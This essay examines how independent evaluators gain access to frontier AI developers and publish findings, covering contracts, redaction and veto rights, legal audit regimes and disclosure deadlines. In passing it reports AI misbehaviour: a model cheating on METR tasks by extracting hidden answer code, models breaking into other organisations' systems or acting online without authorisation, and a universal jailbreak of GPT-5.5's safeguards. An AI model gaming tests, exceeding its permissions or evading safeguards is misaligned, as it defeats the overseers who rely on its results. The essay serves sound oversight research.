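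The rule for conversations with employees is stricter. Apollo can publish information from them only if it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI provides a formal attestation confirming it. If OpenAI declines to provide one, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

An engineer might tell Apollo that a monitor stopped working for a week in August. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can publish the finding under the ordinary redaction rules. If the logs no longer exist, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to attest that the failure happened. If OpenAI refuses, readers might learn that Apollo could not establish whether monitoring had been continuous and that OpenAI had declined to confirm a relevant point, but they would not learn what the engineer said.

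The rule has some advantages. Employees can be wrong, especially about work outside their own team, and a public report shouldn't rest on a casual remark. An attestation also commits the company to a statement that others can hold against it if it turns out to be false.

But attestation works badly for the information that is hardest to get any other way. A company is least likely to confirm a statement that contradicts its official position. Some important testimony is also about things the logs don't record, such as a researcher's belief that managers ignored a warning. Asking for an attestation may also reveal to OpenAI what someone told Apollo. If only three people knew about the failed monitor, the company could probably guess who had talked. Employees who realise this may be less frank, although the companies cite frankness as a reason for confidentiality.

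### Where the signed terms fall short

| Agreement | Team and subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six people; risk assessment | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team | No veto; Anthropic can redact non-public information; METR can say whether this mattered |
| Anthropic and its other evaluators | Includes SecureBio and Accenture | Less than METR's | More limited; Anthropic can approve reports by new firms at first |
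| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people for four months; subversion of human control | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, records and staff | Two reports; no redaction merely for being unfavourable; attestation for employees' statements |
| OpenAI and METR | One large training run; a monitoring test agreed provisionally | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Independent; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
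| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks; OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, raw reasoning, selected tests and transcripts | Editorial control, with redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Interpretability researchers; monitoring and debugging of training | Model internals | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings published |

Evaluators have had the most success in securing the right to describe the limits on their own work. METR has this right at Anthropic, and Apollo Research and Transluce have it at OpenAI. Under the contract excerpts OpenAI published in 2025, even the contract's terms had been confidential. Both companies also work with several evaluators, as the forum asked.

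Only METR's agreement with Anthropic comes close to meeting the forum's condition on access. OpenAI's assessors see what the company judges relevant to a subject agreed in advance. This may be enough to test a particular claim, and it reduces the risk to trade secrets, but it also makes it harder to find problems that nobody thought to include. For instance, an evaluator checking one training run might never learn that an unmonitored agent was working on another.

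The projects at Apollo and Transluce are also much shorter than the continuous assessment that Charnock and colleagues recommend. A company can change its monitoring or start using a new model the week after the evaluators leave. Transluce has agreed with OpenAI to return in early 2027 for a more complete assessment with broader access, but the two have not settled the details.

The forum wanted redactions to be temporary and to protect only a short list of critical interests. Anthropic's right to redact is broader and covers any non-public information. The right Transluce gave OpenAI is also broader, covering intellectual property "and other non-public information". Transluce's published terms set no date after which the redacted material can be published, and they don't mention protection from retaliatory lawsuits.

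Transluce's ban on publishing results about internal-only models conflicts with the evaluators' argument for inside access, which is that a model can be dangerous before the public uses it. The access still has some use, because Transluce can examine such a model and report its findings to the Safety and Security Committee. But it can publish only its assessments of released models. If Transluce found that an internal model was deceiving its supervisors, OpenAI would decide whether the public heard about it.

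### Altman's pledge and OpenAI's answer

Altman had promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Mowshowitz says the same of the whole program and suspects that OpenAI is retreating from the promise, though he credits it for choosing capable evaluators without being required to. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable and that other critics objected to the restrictions on access.

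OpenAI's public answer is that the agreements carry out the White House accord. That may well be true, but the accord requires less than Altman promised, and he has not yet fulfilled his pledge. OpenAI's announcement said its assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. It also called the agreements a first phase. If the 2027 assessment gives Transluce free access to OpenAI's alignment work, the pilots will look like a cautious start.

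Anthropic has done more to keep its promise, but some critics think that even full access would achieve little. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written a month before the agreement, Gyges (2026) objected that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. Gyges also considered METR too small for the job and too close to the company's staff. The point about authority is correct. METR can't order Anthropic to fix a monitor or stop using a model, and it can't stay if Anthropic wants it to leave. But it can publish, and a company that had just invited evaluators in would find it embarrassing to throw them out over a critical report. It is hard to know how much that embarrassment would restrain a company about to release a very profitable model, because neither company has yet faced the choice.

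## The case for audits required by law

Supporters of legally required audits think no company should be able to remove an evaluator for being critical. An evaluator who needs a company's permission to work inside it has a reason to weigh each critical report against the risk of losing access.

The company also has to agree to the terms, which can differ even for the same evaluator. On 20 October 2026, five days after Anthropic announced that it had no veto over METR's embedded team, METR published a smaller review under an older agreement. In that paper, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic chose not to redact anything.

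Even elected officials can have trouble getting answers from a company that doesn't have to give them. After Claude models broke into other organisations' systems, members of Congress asked Anthropic whether anyone had noticed unusual network traffic from the tests before 23 July, and who was responsible for checking the logs. They asked again in a follow-up letter, released by the Office of Rep. Casar, because Anthropic's first reply had not addressed the question, whereas an auditor with legal powers could have demanded the logs.

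In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) asked whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. Karpf doubts that any voluntary plan can, because companies competing for customers and investors will pursue profit unless regulation changes what is profitable. Amodei partly agrees, and his September essay called on governments to require other frontier companies to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators.

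### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to federal bank examiners, who work on site year-round at the largest American banks. US law lets examiners investigate all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. OpenAI limits its assessors to a subject agreed in advance, which a bank cannot do with its examiners.

The examiner reports to the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal official who grants national banks their charters. If the examiner finds a serious weakness, the Comptroller's agency can order the bank to correct it, fine the bank or remove its executives. A bank may appeal a finding, but it cannot dismiss the examiner, and anyone who corruptly obstructs an examination can go to prison for up to five years. Banks accept this because they cannot operate without the government's permission. AI developers in the United States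 need no such permission, so a law that gave auditors a right of entry would also have to create a penalty for refusing them.

Regulators, rather than the bank, also decide when an examination takes place. The Star's *Wall Street watchdogs pause some cyber exams after Mythos shock* (2026) reported that regulators had delayed some examinations of large banks' computer security after Anthropic's Mythos model appeared. People familiar with the decision said that examiners were still working with the banks and that the delay did not mean less oversight.

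Gyges considers the comparison with METR so implausible that he calls it a lie. He points out that Anthropic could at least have signed a contract giving a professional auditor enforceable powers beyond a right to publish. Such a contract would be weaker than a law, since Anthropic could decline to renew it, but the auditor could go to court if the company cut off its access early.

METR can publish its findings, which bank examiners cannot do. Bank examination reports belong to the regulator, and a bank may not reveal even its own rating. The usual reasons are that a bad rating could cause a bank run, and that banks are franker with examiners who keep what they learn confidential. The public normally sees only formal enforcement orders.

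This secrecy can hide supervisors' failures as well as a bank's. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. Depositors and investors did not know about the warnings. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not acted forcefully enough. Examiners' powers also depend on how the government of the day wants them used. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee had asked regulators to scrap recent policies that made it harder for examiners to criticise banks.

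Nuclear power regulation offers a better model for combining legal authority with publication. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces the idea of embedded evaluators to the resident inspectors whom the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at power plants. The commission's rules require a plant to give inspectors immediate access "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees" and forbid plant staff to warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. The commission publishes most inspection reports but withholds security details. Amodei and Altman promised evaluators much the same access, but without a legal requirement their companies could withdraw it.

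### Government testers without legal powers

The best-known government testers of AI models lack the legal right of access that nuclear inspectors have. Neither the UK AI Security Institute nor the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, can legally require a developer to show it an unreleased model.

The British institute publishes its own reports on named models, including some of the most capable American ones. CAISI has been less open about American models. Its predecessor published joint reports with the British institute in 2024 on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, but CAISI's best-known public evaluations since then have covered Chinese models such as DeepSeek's, which anyone can download and test without permission. The public often learns about CAISI's work on American models only from the developer's system card.

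A dispute over GPT-5.5 in April 2026 showed how little a government tester can do if a developer wants to release a model. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the British institute found the model was the best in the world at the time at individual hacking tasks. It could also complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. Anthropic had restricted a model of similar ability, Mythos, to selected organisations. OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.5 to the public, with safeguards to block dangerous requests and fewer restrictions for customers it had vetted.

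The British institute tested those safeguards too. Its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, which works across a range of prohibited requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. It also said other outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious hacking jailbreak they had verified. But the institute could not properly test the final version itself, and OpenAI released the model.

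In the Transformer article, Shakeel Hashim objected that the public had only OpenAI's assurance that GPT-5.5's repaired safeguards worked, and argued that no developer should make the final decision about a model this capable. He did not claim that GPT-5.5 was dangerous. The repair may have worked, and OpenAI could also monitor users and ban suspicious accounts. The institute could tell the public that it had found a jailbreak, which many contract testers could not do, but it had no power to delay the release until it had checked the repair.

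The US government has found ways to block models without clear legal power to do so. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, wrote that under the June 2026 executive order a developer could apparently release a model over the government's objections, but would have to fear legal and financial retaliation. The administration had also suddenly restricted access to Anthropic's models, citing only vague national security concerns. By August, the administration was regularly preventing releases without specifying its criteria, according to ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

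Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) describes an administration using increasingly drastic powers without a coherent strategy. Testing in the United States is therefore officially voluntary but not entirely so in practice. The public gets few of the benefits of a compulsory audit, because nobody has to publish the standard a model failed or the evidence of the failure.

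### What the law now requires

The European Union has gone furthest. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can do this if a developer's documents don't settle whether it is complying with the Act, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a danger from the most capable models that could spread across the EU. It can request source code and access to the model through an API or other technical means. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

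The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or order the developer to withdraw or recall it, but developers do not need its approval to release one. The experts it appoints must protect confidential information, and the Act gives them no right to publish their own findings, which makes them more like bank examiners than METR.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice adds more routine testing. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks. The two main exceptions are for models at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, and for developers that search early for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The developer chooses the evaluator and reports the results to the Commission's AI Office, while the public gets at most a summary. The code also contains the promise, described earlier, not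 to retaliate against evaluators. Meta refused to sign the code, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

The EU AI Act may not cover the models that most worry METR and Apollo Research. It exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. If a developer uses a model only for its own research, the Commission may have no right to evaluate it, even if the model is more dangerous than any on the market.

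California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers some of this internal use but gives outside testers no access. Large developers must regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also publish a safety framework that describes their approach to using outside evaluators, and report how far such evaluators were involved each time they release a new model. A developer could apparently comply by reporting that it had used none. A developer that removes trade secrets or other sensitive material from a published document must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. The state can fine developers for violations, but the law doesn't let anyone block a release. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits, but Governor Gavin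 Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also sets up an office inside the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, but it does not put examiners inside AI companies or require the state's approval before a release.

ARI counted three states with laws on frontier safety frameworks by August 2026. Some campaigners want states to check whether developers follow those frameworks. In April, AVERI, the auditing institute that tested Gemini, endorsed an Illinois bill that built on the California and New York laws by adding such checks.

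### The proposals in Congress

Congress has not passed a law on testing frontier models, but its members had put forward three major proposals by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, published that month, reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

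The proposals in Congress differ in how much control a regulator would have before a model is released. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to bank supervision because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators would work for the government, so how much the public learned from them would depend on what the law or the regulator let them publish. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

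All three are still far from becoming law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported at the end of November that legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and their leaders support a bill, but the White House may resist. Concern exists in both parties, though. After the summer's incidents, Sen. Banks, a Republican, urged the administration to consider ways to see more of what unreleased models do (Office of Sen. Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026).

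Some developers now say they want binding rules. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that transparency was no longer enough and that models, like aircraft, should have to pass tests and audits. He said the government should be able to block or reverse an unsafe release. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposed requiring frontier developers to undergo outside evaluation. The Decoder reports that each developer would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it within six months of the rules taking effect. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing the most lenient one. Amodei's November essay also proposed legal limits on how fast AI systems may improve themselves.

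Anthropic's support weakens one common argument against compulsory audits, that no frontier developer could tolerate them. It does not prove that its proposals are good for the public. A leading company may welcome rules that its rivals find harder to follow, and Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of trying to capture its regulators.

### Whether governments would do it better

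The most practical objection is that very few people can do the work. Gyges notes that METR, one of the most experienced evaluators, has told reporters it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. If the law suddenly required every frontier developer to be audited, many of the auditors would be inexperienced, and a poor audit can give the public false confidence. Government agencies would have to compete for staff with some of the richest companies in the world.

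Supporters of mandatory audits can cite the UK AI Security Institute as proof that a government can recruit capable testers, since its staff broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours. The institute has also made mistakes, including a test in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. A law could also require developers to admit accredited private auditors, which would create a guaranteed market and give firms a reason to train auditors. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, though no law requires them to.

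The risk of political pressure is a harder objection to answer. President Biden had ordered AI companies to test their models and share the results with the government before release, but Trump revoked that order on the first day of his second term. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, his administration later opposed Anthropic's plan to give 120 companies access to Mythos instead of about 50. Transformer reports that Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, had been lined up to run CAISI, but the Commerce Department changed its mind during the hiring process. The government has also had a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military work, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. An official who wanted to punish Anthropic could do a lot of damage if they had the power to delay its models.

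Supporters reply that this danger already exists and that a good law would reduce it. An administration that blocks models on unspecified criteria can treat a friendly company better than a hostile one, and neither the disfavored company nor the public can easily show that it did. A statute could make the regulator publish its criteria, give written reasons and defend them in court. It would also be harder to reverse than an executive order, which a new president can cancel in a day. But the Law360 story shows that officials can still discourage bank examiners from using statutory powers they have had for generations.

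Government secrecy is a particular problem because intelligence agencies want some of the same information as safety testers. The US National Security Agency found a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows and kept it secret for years so that it could use it. The agency told Microsoft only after its hacking tools had leaked, and criminals and hostile states then used the flaw to attack computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. A government that found a model unusually good at hacking might have a similar reason to keep quiet. A law can make publication the normal outcome, as it does for nuclear inspections, but lawmakers would have to write that into the statute, because an agency left to itself may well prefer to keep its findings confidential, as bank supervisors do.

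Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A law that listed particular tests could be out of date before it took effect, and companies might do well on those tests while neglecting newer dangers. Supporters of the Illinois approach avoid this by asking auditors to check whether a company has kept its own published promises, which it can update as the technology changes. But companies that face penalties for breaking promises have a reason to promise less.

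A law could instead specify what auditors may see and whom they must tell, and let them choose the tests. Companies would not know in advance exactly what they had to pass. But such a law would have helped with GPT-5.5. The British institute already knew how to test the safeguards but had no right to test the final version before OpenAI released it.

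## Whether a company may redact, approve or withdraw from a report

Until a law settles what auditors may publish, developers and evaluators decide it by contract. These contracts contain five forms of company control, from strongest to weakest: approving the whole text, leaving the assessment without the public finding out (a silent exit), removing passages without notice, removing passages while the evaluator states whether they mattered, and only reading the report shortly before publication. One contract can combine several of these, and each affects what readers can conclude when a report contains nothing alarming.

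### Approval of the whole text

A company with an approval right can block a report or demand changes before publication. METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol opens with a notice that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. In a footnote, METR (2026) explains that the two sides informally understood that OpenAI would check for confidential material and would not judge METR's conclusions about safety. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to mistake the evaluation for robust oversight.

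The post reports findings that are unflattering to OpenAI. METR detected cheating by the model more often than by any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The cheating also made METR's main measurement unreliable. This measurement is the length of software task, in hours of human work, at which the model fails half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

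Readers have good reason to believe these findings, because OpenAI would have preferred a report without them. They learn less from the reassuring parts of the report. METR judged that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing models at software and research, relying partly on test scores that OpenAI had shared. If the scores had suggested that it was, OpenAI could have blocked that conclusion.

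Anthropic had a veto over METR's October review of its risk report and did not use it. This offers some reassurance about how companies behave, but the evidence comes only from published reports, and readers cannot tell how many others companies have blocked.

### Silent exit

A company with only a right of silent exit cannot rewrite the report, but it can withdraw without the public ever learning that it took part. The main example is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the study described earlier of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

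Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company. After each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, METR wrote the public report. No company had the right to approve the public report, and METR considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements.

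A company could withdraw from the study for any reason until it approved the release of its information. The private reports came before that step, so a company could apparently read METR's conclusions about it before deciding whether to stay. Four companies stayed. Readers cannot tell whether a developer missing from the study withdrew, refused to join or was never invited.

A right to withdraw silently gives a company less control than a right to approve the report. A company that objects to one paragraph can only withdraw entirely, which means giving up the credit for taking part, and in a joint study the findings about its competitors still appear. But it may be able to get the paragraph changed by threatening to withdraw, and readers would not hear about that either.

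### Redaction without notice

Some agreements let a company remove passages without telling readers. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which grades AI companies on safety, recorded an arrangement in which evaluators could publish independently after company review and "possible redaction". The remaining text may be accurate, but readers can't assume that something didn't happen because the report doesn't mention it. For example, a report that describes two incidents in which a model deceived its supervisors may have left out four others.

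The *Frontier Risk Report* discloses only some of its redactions. Companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledged was a subjective decision. At the top of the report, METR states that, apart from the exceptions noted in the text, the companies removed nothing important to those conclusions. It also acknowledges that it did not note the removal of a number of "interesting pieces of color".

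That assurance helps readers judge whether METR's main conclusion would hold if they could read everything. It helps less with other questions, such as which of the four companies has the worst monitoring, because METR might have removed a detail that answered one of them without having any reason to tell readers.

### Redaction with a statement of its effect

METR's fullest redaction statement concerns Anthropic's own report on Claude Opus 4.6. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judged the company's five redactions on four criteria:

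- their general nature and scope
- whether the reasons Anthropic gave were right
- whether they struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's
- whether the missing text was material to any of METR's disagreements with the report

Anthropic had marked four of the five redacted passages as protecting intellectual property. METR found that one of those four contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive. It also thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm to itself. Overall, METR found that publishing the five passages would have done Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk. Readers of METR's statement still can't see the passages, but they know roughly what the passages were about and that an outsider found them unimportant.

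The statement did not cover everything that influenced METR. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have published its private answers to METR's questions, and some of those answers changed the review. METR had found a significant problem with Anthropic's evidence on whether its training tasks encouraged the model to seek power. Anthropic then told METR privately about additional scans of those tasks and a check by human reviewers, and METR downgraded the problem to minor. METR did disclose one awkward detail, that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, but readers cannot judge whether the rest of the information should have reassured METR.

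Information that a company leaves out of a report from the start may not count as a redaction. For its updated review of Anthropic's claims about automated research, METR (2026) received a separate confidential document with an internal review and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up the company's work. A statement about blacked-out passages in the public report would not cover anything in that document.

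A redaction statement is also more informative if it indicates whether the missing material would strengthen or weaken the case for safety. If the evaluator writes only that the material was important, readers can't tell which. When the redactions are substantial, as they were in METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, readers need to know.

### Advance notice, and what evaluators leave out

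The weakest form of control lets a company read the report before publication but leaves the evaluator to decide what to print. METR sent the four companies a draft of the *Frontier Risk Report* a week before publication and told them that it was not asking for approval. It then made minor corrections and added some information that the companies supplied.

An evaluator's decisions may still depend on the company's goodwill. METR writes that its work relies on strong relationships with developers and that this affected the study. Partly for that reason, it let companies withdraw silently. It objected to redactions only when it had a fairly strong case, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment.

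METR connects these omissions to its relationships, so a few of the claims would probably have appeared in a report on a company it didn't need to work with again. Leaving out a weak and marginal claim is ordinary editing, though, and METR stands by its conclusions. An agreement that gave the company no right to approve, redact or withdraw from the report would not have prevented the omissions, which readers know about only because METR disclosed them.

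Summaries of a report can easily omit such admissions. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its supporters, calls the study "the most rigorous independent assessment" of catastrophic AI risks so far and mentions neither the silent exit nor the redactions.

Evaluators can at least show readers what changed between drafts. In May 2026, METR published both its original review of Anthropic's claims about automated research and the updated one, with an appendix on the differences (METR, 2026). If evaluators did the same after a company commented on a draft, readers could judge whether the comments had corrected errors or softened criticism.

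### How withheld reports distort the record

These terms can greatly affect how many adverse reports are published. In an invented example, evaluators carry out 100 assessments, and 20 reach an adverse conclusion. If companies have a silent exit and withdraw from half of the adverse assessments, 10 adverse reports are published. If companies have a veto and block 18 of the 20, only 2 are published. All the favourable reports are published in every case.

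| Rule | Reports published | Adverse reports | Share adverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything appears | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Silent exit from half of the adverse assessments | 90 | 10 | 11% |
| Veto of 18 adverse reports | 82 | 2 | 2.4% |

A veto misleads people asking about the industry as a whole, such as a legislator deciding whether developers need more regulation. The legislator would think that about one assessment in forty goes badly, when the true figure is one in five. Each of the 80 favourable reports is still accurate, so someone interested in just one of those models loses nothing.

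Redaction can add to the distortion. If 10 adverse reports remained after the silent withdrawals and redactions made 4 of them look neutral, readers would count only 6 adverse reports in 90, or 6.7%.

Real figures from medicine look similar. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to the versions published in medical journals. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Journals never published 22 of the other 36 trials, and published 11 in a form that made the result look positive. A doctor who relied on the journals would have thought 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA considered only 51% positive. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the drug companies had held back the bad results or the journals had rejected them.

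### When withdrawals are public

Withholding information may hurt a company if everyone knows it is doing so. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981, about sellers who can prove how good their products are. The argument also applies to developers that can publish or withhold an assessment but can't falsify it.

Suppose five developers have safety scores of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. If none publishes, readers assume each has the average score, 6. The developers with 10 and 8 do better by publishing. Readers then expect an average of 4 from the remaining three, so the developer with 6 publishes too. The average of the last two is 3, so the developer with 4 also has a reason to publish. Only the developer with 2 stays silent, and readers can work out its score.

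In the earlier example, if withdrawals were public, readers would see 10 adverse reports, 80 favourable ones and the names of the 10 companies that withdrew. They could reasonably suspect each of those companies of hiding a bad result, even if some companies withdrew for other reasons. If 5 companies with favourable results had also withdrawn, perhaps because they were short of staff, 10 of the 15 withdrawals (67%) would still involve adverse results, more than three times the rate among all assessments. A company with a mildly bad result might well prefer publishing it to falling under that suspicion.

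The argument fails if readers don't know whether there is anything to withhold, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985. A company creates this uncertainty when it withdraws from a report without saying so. If another 200 models were never assessed, the 10 whose adverse results were withdrawn make up less than 5% of the 210 models with no report, so readers have little reason to suspect any one of them.

Readers also cannot treat a company's silence as proof of the worst if publishing would itself harm the company. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that some companies with fairly good news will then keep quiet too. For an AI developer, the harm could be revealing a trade secret, which is one of the reasons companies give for redaction.

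Readers also have to draw the right conclusion when a report is missing. In a laboratory experiment that Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin published in 2021, one player saw a secret number and chose whether to reveal it to another, who had to guess it. Players tended to hide low numbers, and the guessers did not allow for this enough, so they guessed too high when the number was hidden. Busy customers choosing an AI model may be even less suspicious of a missing report.

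Finally, a company may refuse to take part if it cannot withdraw silently. METR offered the silent exit to make participation easier, and the study gave it unusually deep access to four of the most important developers. If a rule against silent exits led 30 of the 100 companies in the example to refuse, and those 30 were typical, readers would see 14 adverse reports in 70, which is the correct 20%. But if 15 of the 30 would have done badly, readers would see only 5 in 70, or 7%, which is more misleading than the result with silent exits. Evaluators could reduce this problem by publishing which companies they invited and which declined.

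### Registering each assessment at the start

A public register of evaluations would make it hard for a company to withdraw from a report unnoticed. When an assessment began, the evaluator would record the company, the subject, the expected publication date and the company's rights over the text. The entry would stay open until the report appeared or someone explained why it had not. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes a list of evaluations, but it covers only reports that METR published, so it cannot serve as such a register.

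The main obstacle to a public register is secrecy about unreleased models. METR keeps secret which developer it is working with and when (METR, 2026), and a register entry could reveal that a new model is coming. A registrar could keep such entries sealed until the model's release or a fixed date, whichever came first. The fixed date would ensure that entries became public even if the company never released the model.

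Assessments of a whole company do not have this problem. METR designed the *Frontier Risk Report* to be repeated at regular intervals, whatever the companies were about to release, so announcing it in advance would have revealed little. OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 already work a little like a register, since the public knows who the assessors are and what each will study, and people will notice if Apollo Research's reports never appear.

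US law requires many clinical trials to be publicly registered and to post results within a year of finishing. In 2020 Nicholas DeVito and colleagues found that only 41% of the trials covered had met the deadline. Registration did not make the others publish on time, but it let researchers identify them.

### A neutral party and a copy for the regulator

When a company and an evaluator disagree about a redaction, the company usually decides. METR thought Anthropic could safely publish part of one passage in its sabotage report but could not require it to. Transluce's final appeal is to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Someone also has to judge whether OpenAI's stated reasons for cutting Apollo's reports are the real ones.

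A neutral party could read the full text, hear both sides and decide whether to print, paraphrase, delay or remove the passage. American judges do something similar in freedom of information cases, where they can read withheld documents in private and order the government to release them. METR's four criteria would be a reasonable starting point. The company would have to agree in advance to accept the decision, and the person deciding would need technical knowledge and the company's trust. Even then, the review would help only when an evaluator was willing to object, which METR often was not during its 2026 study.

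Evaluators could also be required to send the full version of every report to a regulator. If this duty began when an assessment was registered, a company could not avoid it by withdrawing after seeing the results. The regulator would know about all 20 adverse assessments in the example and could act on them without publishing trade secrets.

Informing a regulator may not be enough to inform everyone else. In the case of the antidepressant trials, the FDA had the unfavourable results while doctors were reading the favourable ones. In a large industry, a regulator could correct the overall picture without naming anyone by publishing a yearly count, such as 20 adverse assessments out of 100. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so a count of one or two would lead people to guess which company it was, and the companies might object to the count as strongly as to the report.

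## Whether disclosure deadlines suit findings about models

A company that can't stop a report may still be able to delay it until the findings no longer matter. In software security, disclosure deadlines limit such delays while giving the vendor time to repair the flaw before publication. Deadlines work best when someone can repair the flaw, which is often uncertain with AI models.

A software bug usually has a clear fix, but *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) points out that fixing a model may mean retraining it, changing its design or redefining what it is for. People also expect models to make some mistakes. Thousands of emails slipping past a spam filter may call for only a minor update, but a reliable method of getting past it is worth reporting. Cattell and colleagues therefore want developers to publish what each model is meant to do, along with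 the known problems they can't or won't fix in the next year. If a tester finds a problem on that list, an embargo would give the developer time for a fix it doesn't expect to make that year.

Publishing without a patch has some precedent. CERT/CC listed the difficulties of disclosure for internet-connected devices, then recognised that many also apply to AI systems. In 2020 it warned the public that attackers could fool a whole class of machine learning systems, although no single vendor could fix the weakness. The warning was still useful because it told people not to rely too heavily on those systems. How long a tester should wait before giving such a warning depends on what they have found.

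### A safeguard the company can repair

Suppose a tester finds a jailbreak that makes a public model write working cyberattacks. Publishing the prompts endangers the people those attacks would hit, but so does waiting if criminals find the jailbreak too.

A flaw that a filter can block is the closest case to an ordinary software bug. It can be easier to fix, because a company that runs the model on its own computers can add the filter for every user at once, without anyone installing an update. The company can't do this for a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

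An embargo on a finding about a model should end when the repair has passed a new test, or on a set date if it never does. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, adopted in August 2026, Transluce generally publishes security vulnerabilities in public systems, including universal jailbreaks, within 60 days of telling the developer. They can agree on a longer wait if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. Transluce may choose not to give advance notice to developers that retaliate against researchers or don't offer them a safe harbor. In 2023, Google researchers gave OpenAI 90 days before publishing a way to make ChatGPT reveal parts of its training data.

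The new test matters because a filter may block the reported prompts but not reworded versions of them. Transluce may keep some of its attack prompts private so that it can check for this. The flaw may also return in a later version of the model, so Cattell and colleagues propose saving the original examples and rerunning them regularly. Outside testers need their own good records, since they can't reproduce a flaw once the company has changed the model.

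### A dangerous ability that has no patch

A model that can guide a novice through growing a pathogen is harder to fix, because much of the knowledge involved also makes it useful to biologists. The company can block requests, restrict who gets the model or postpone its release, but the ability remains for anyone who steals the weights or defeats the safeguards. If testers had to withhold the finding until the company fixed the problem, they might never be able to publish it.

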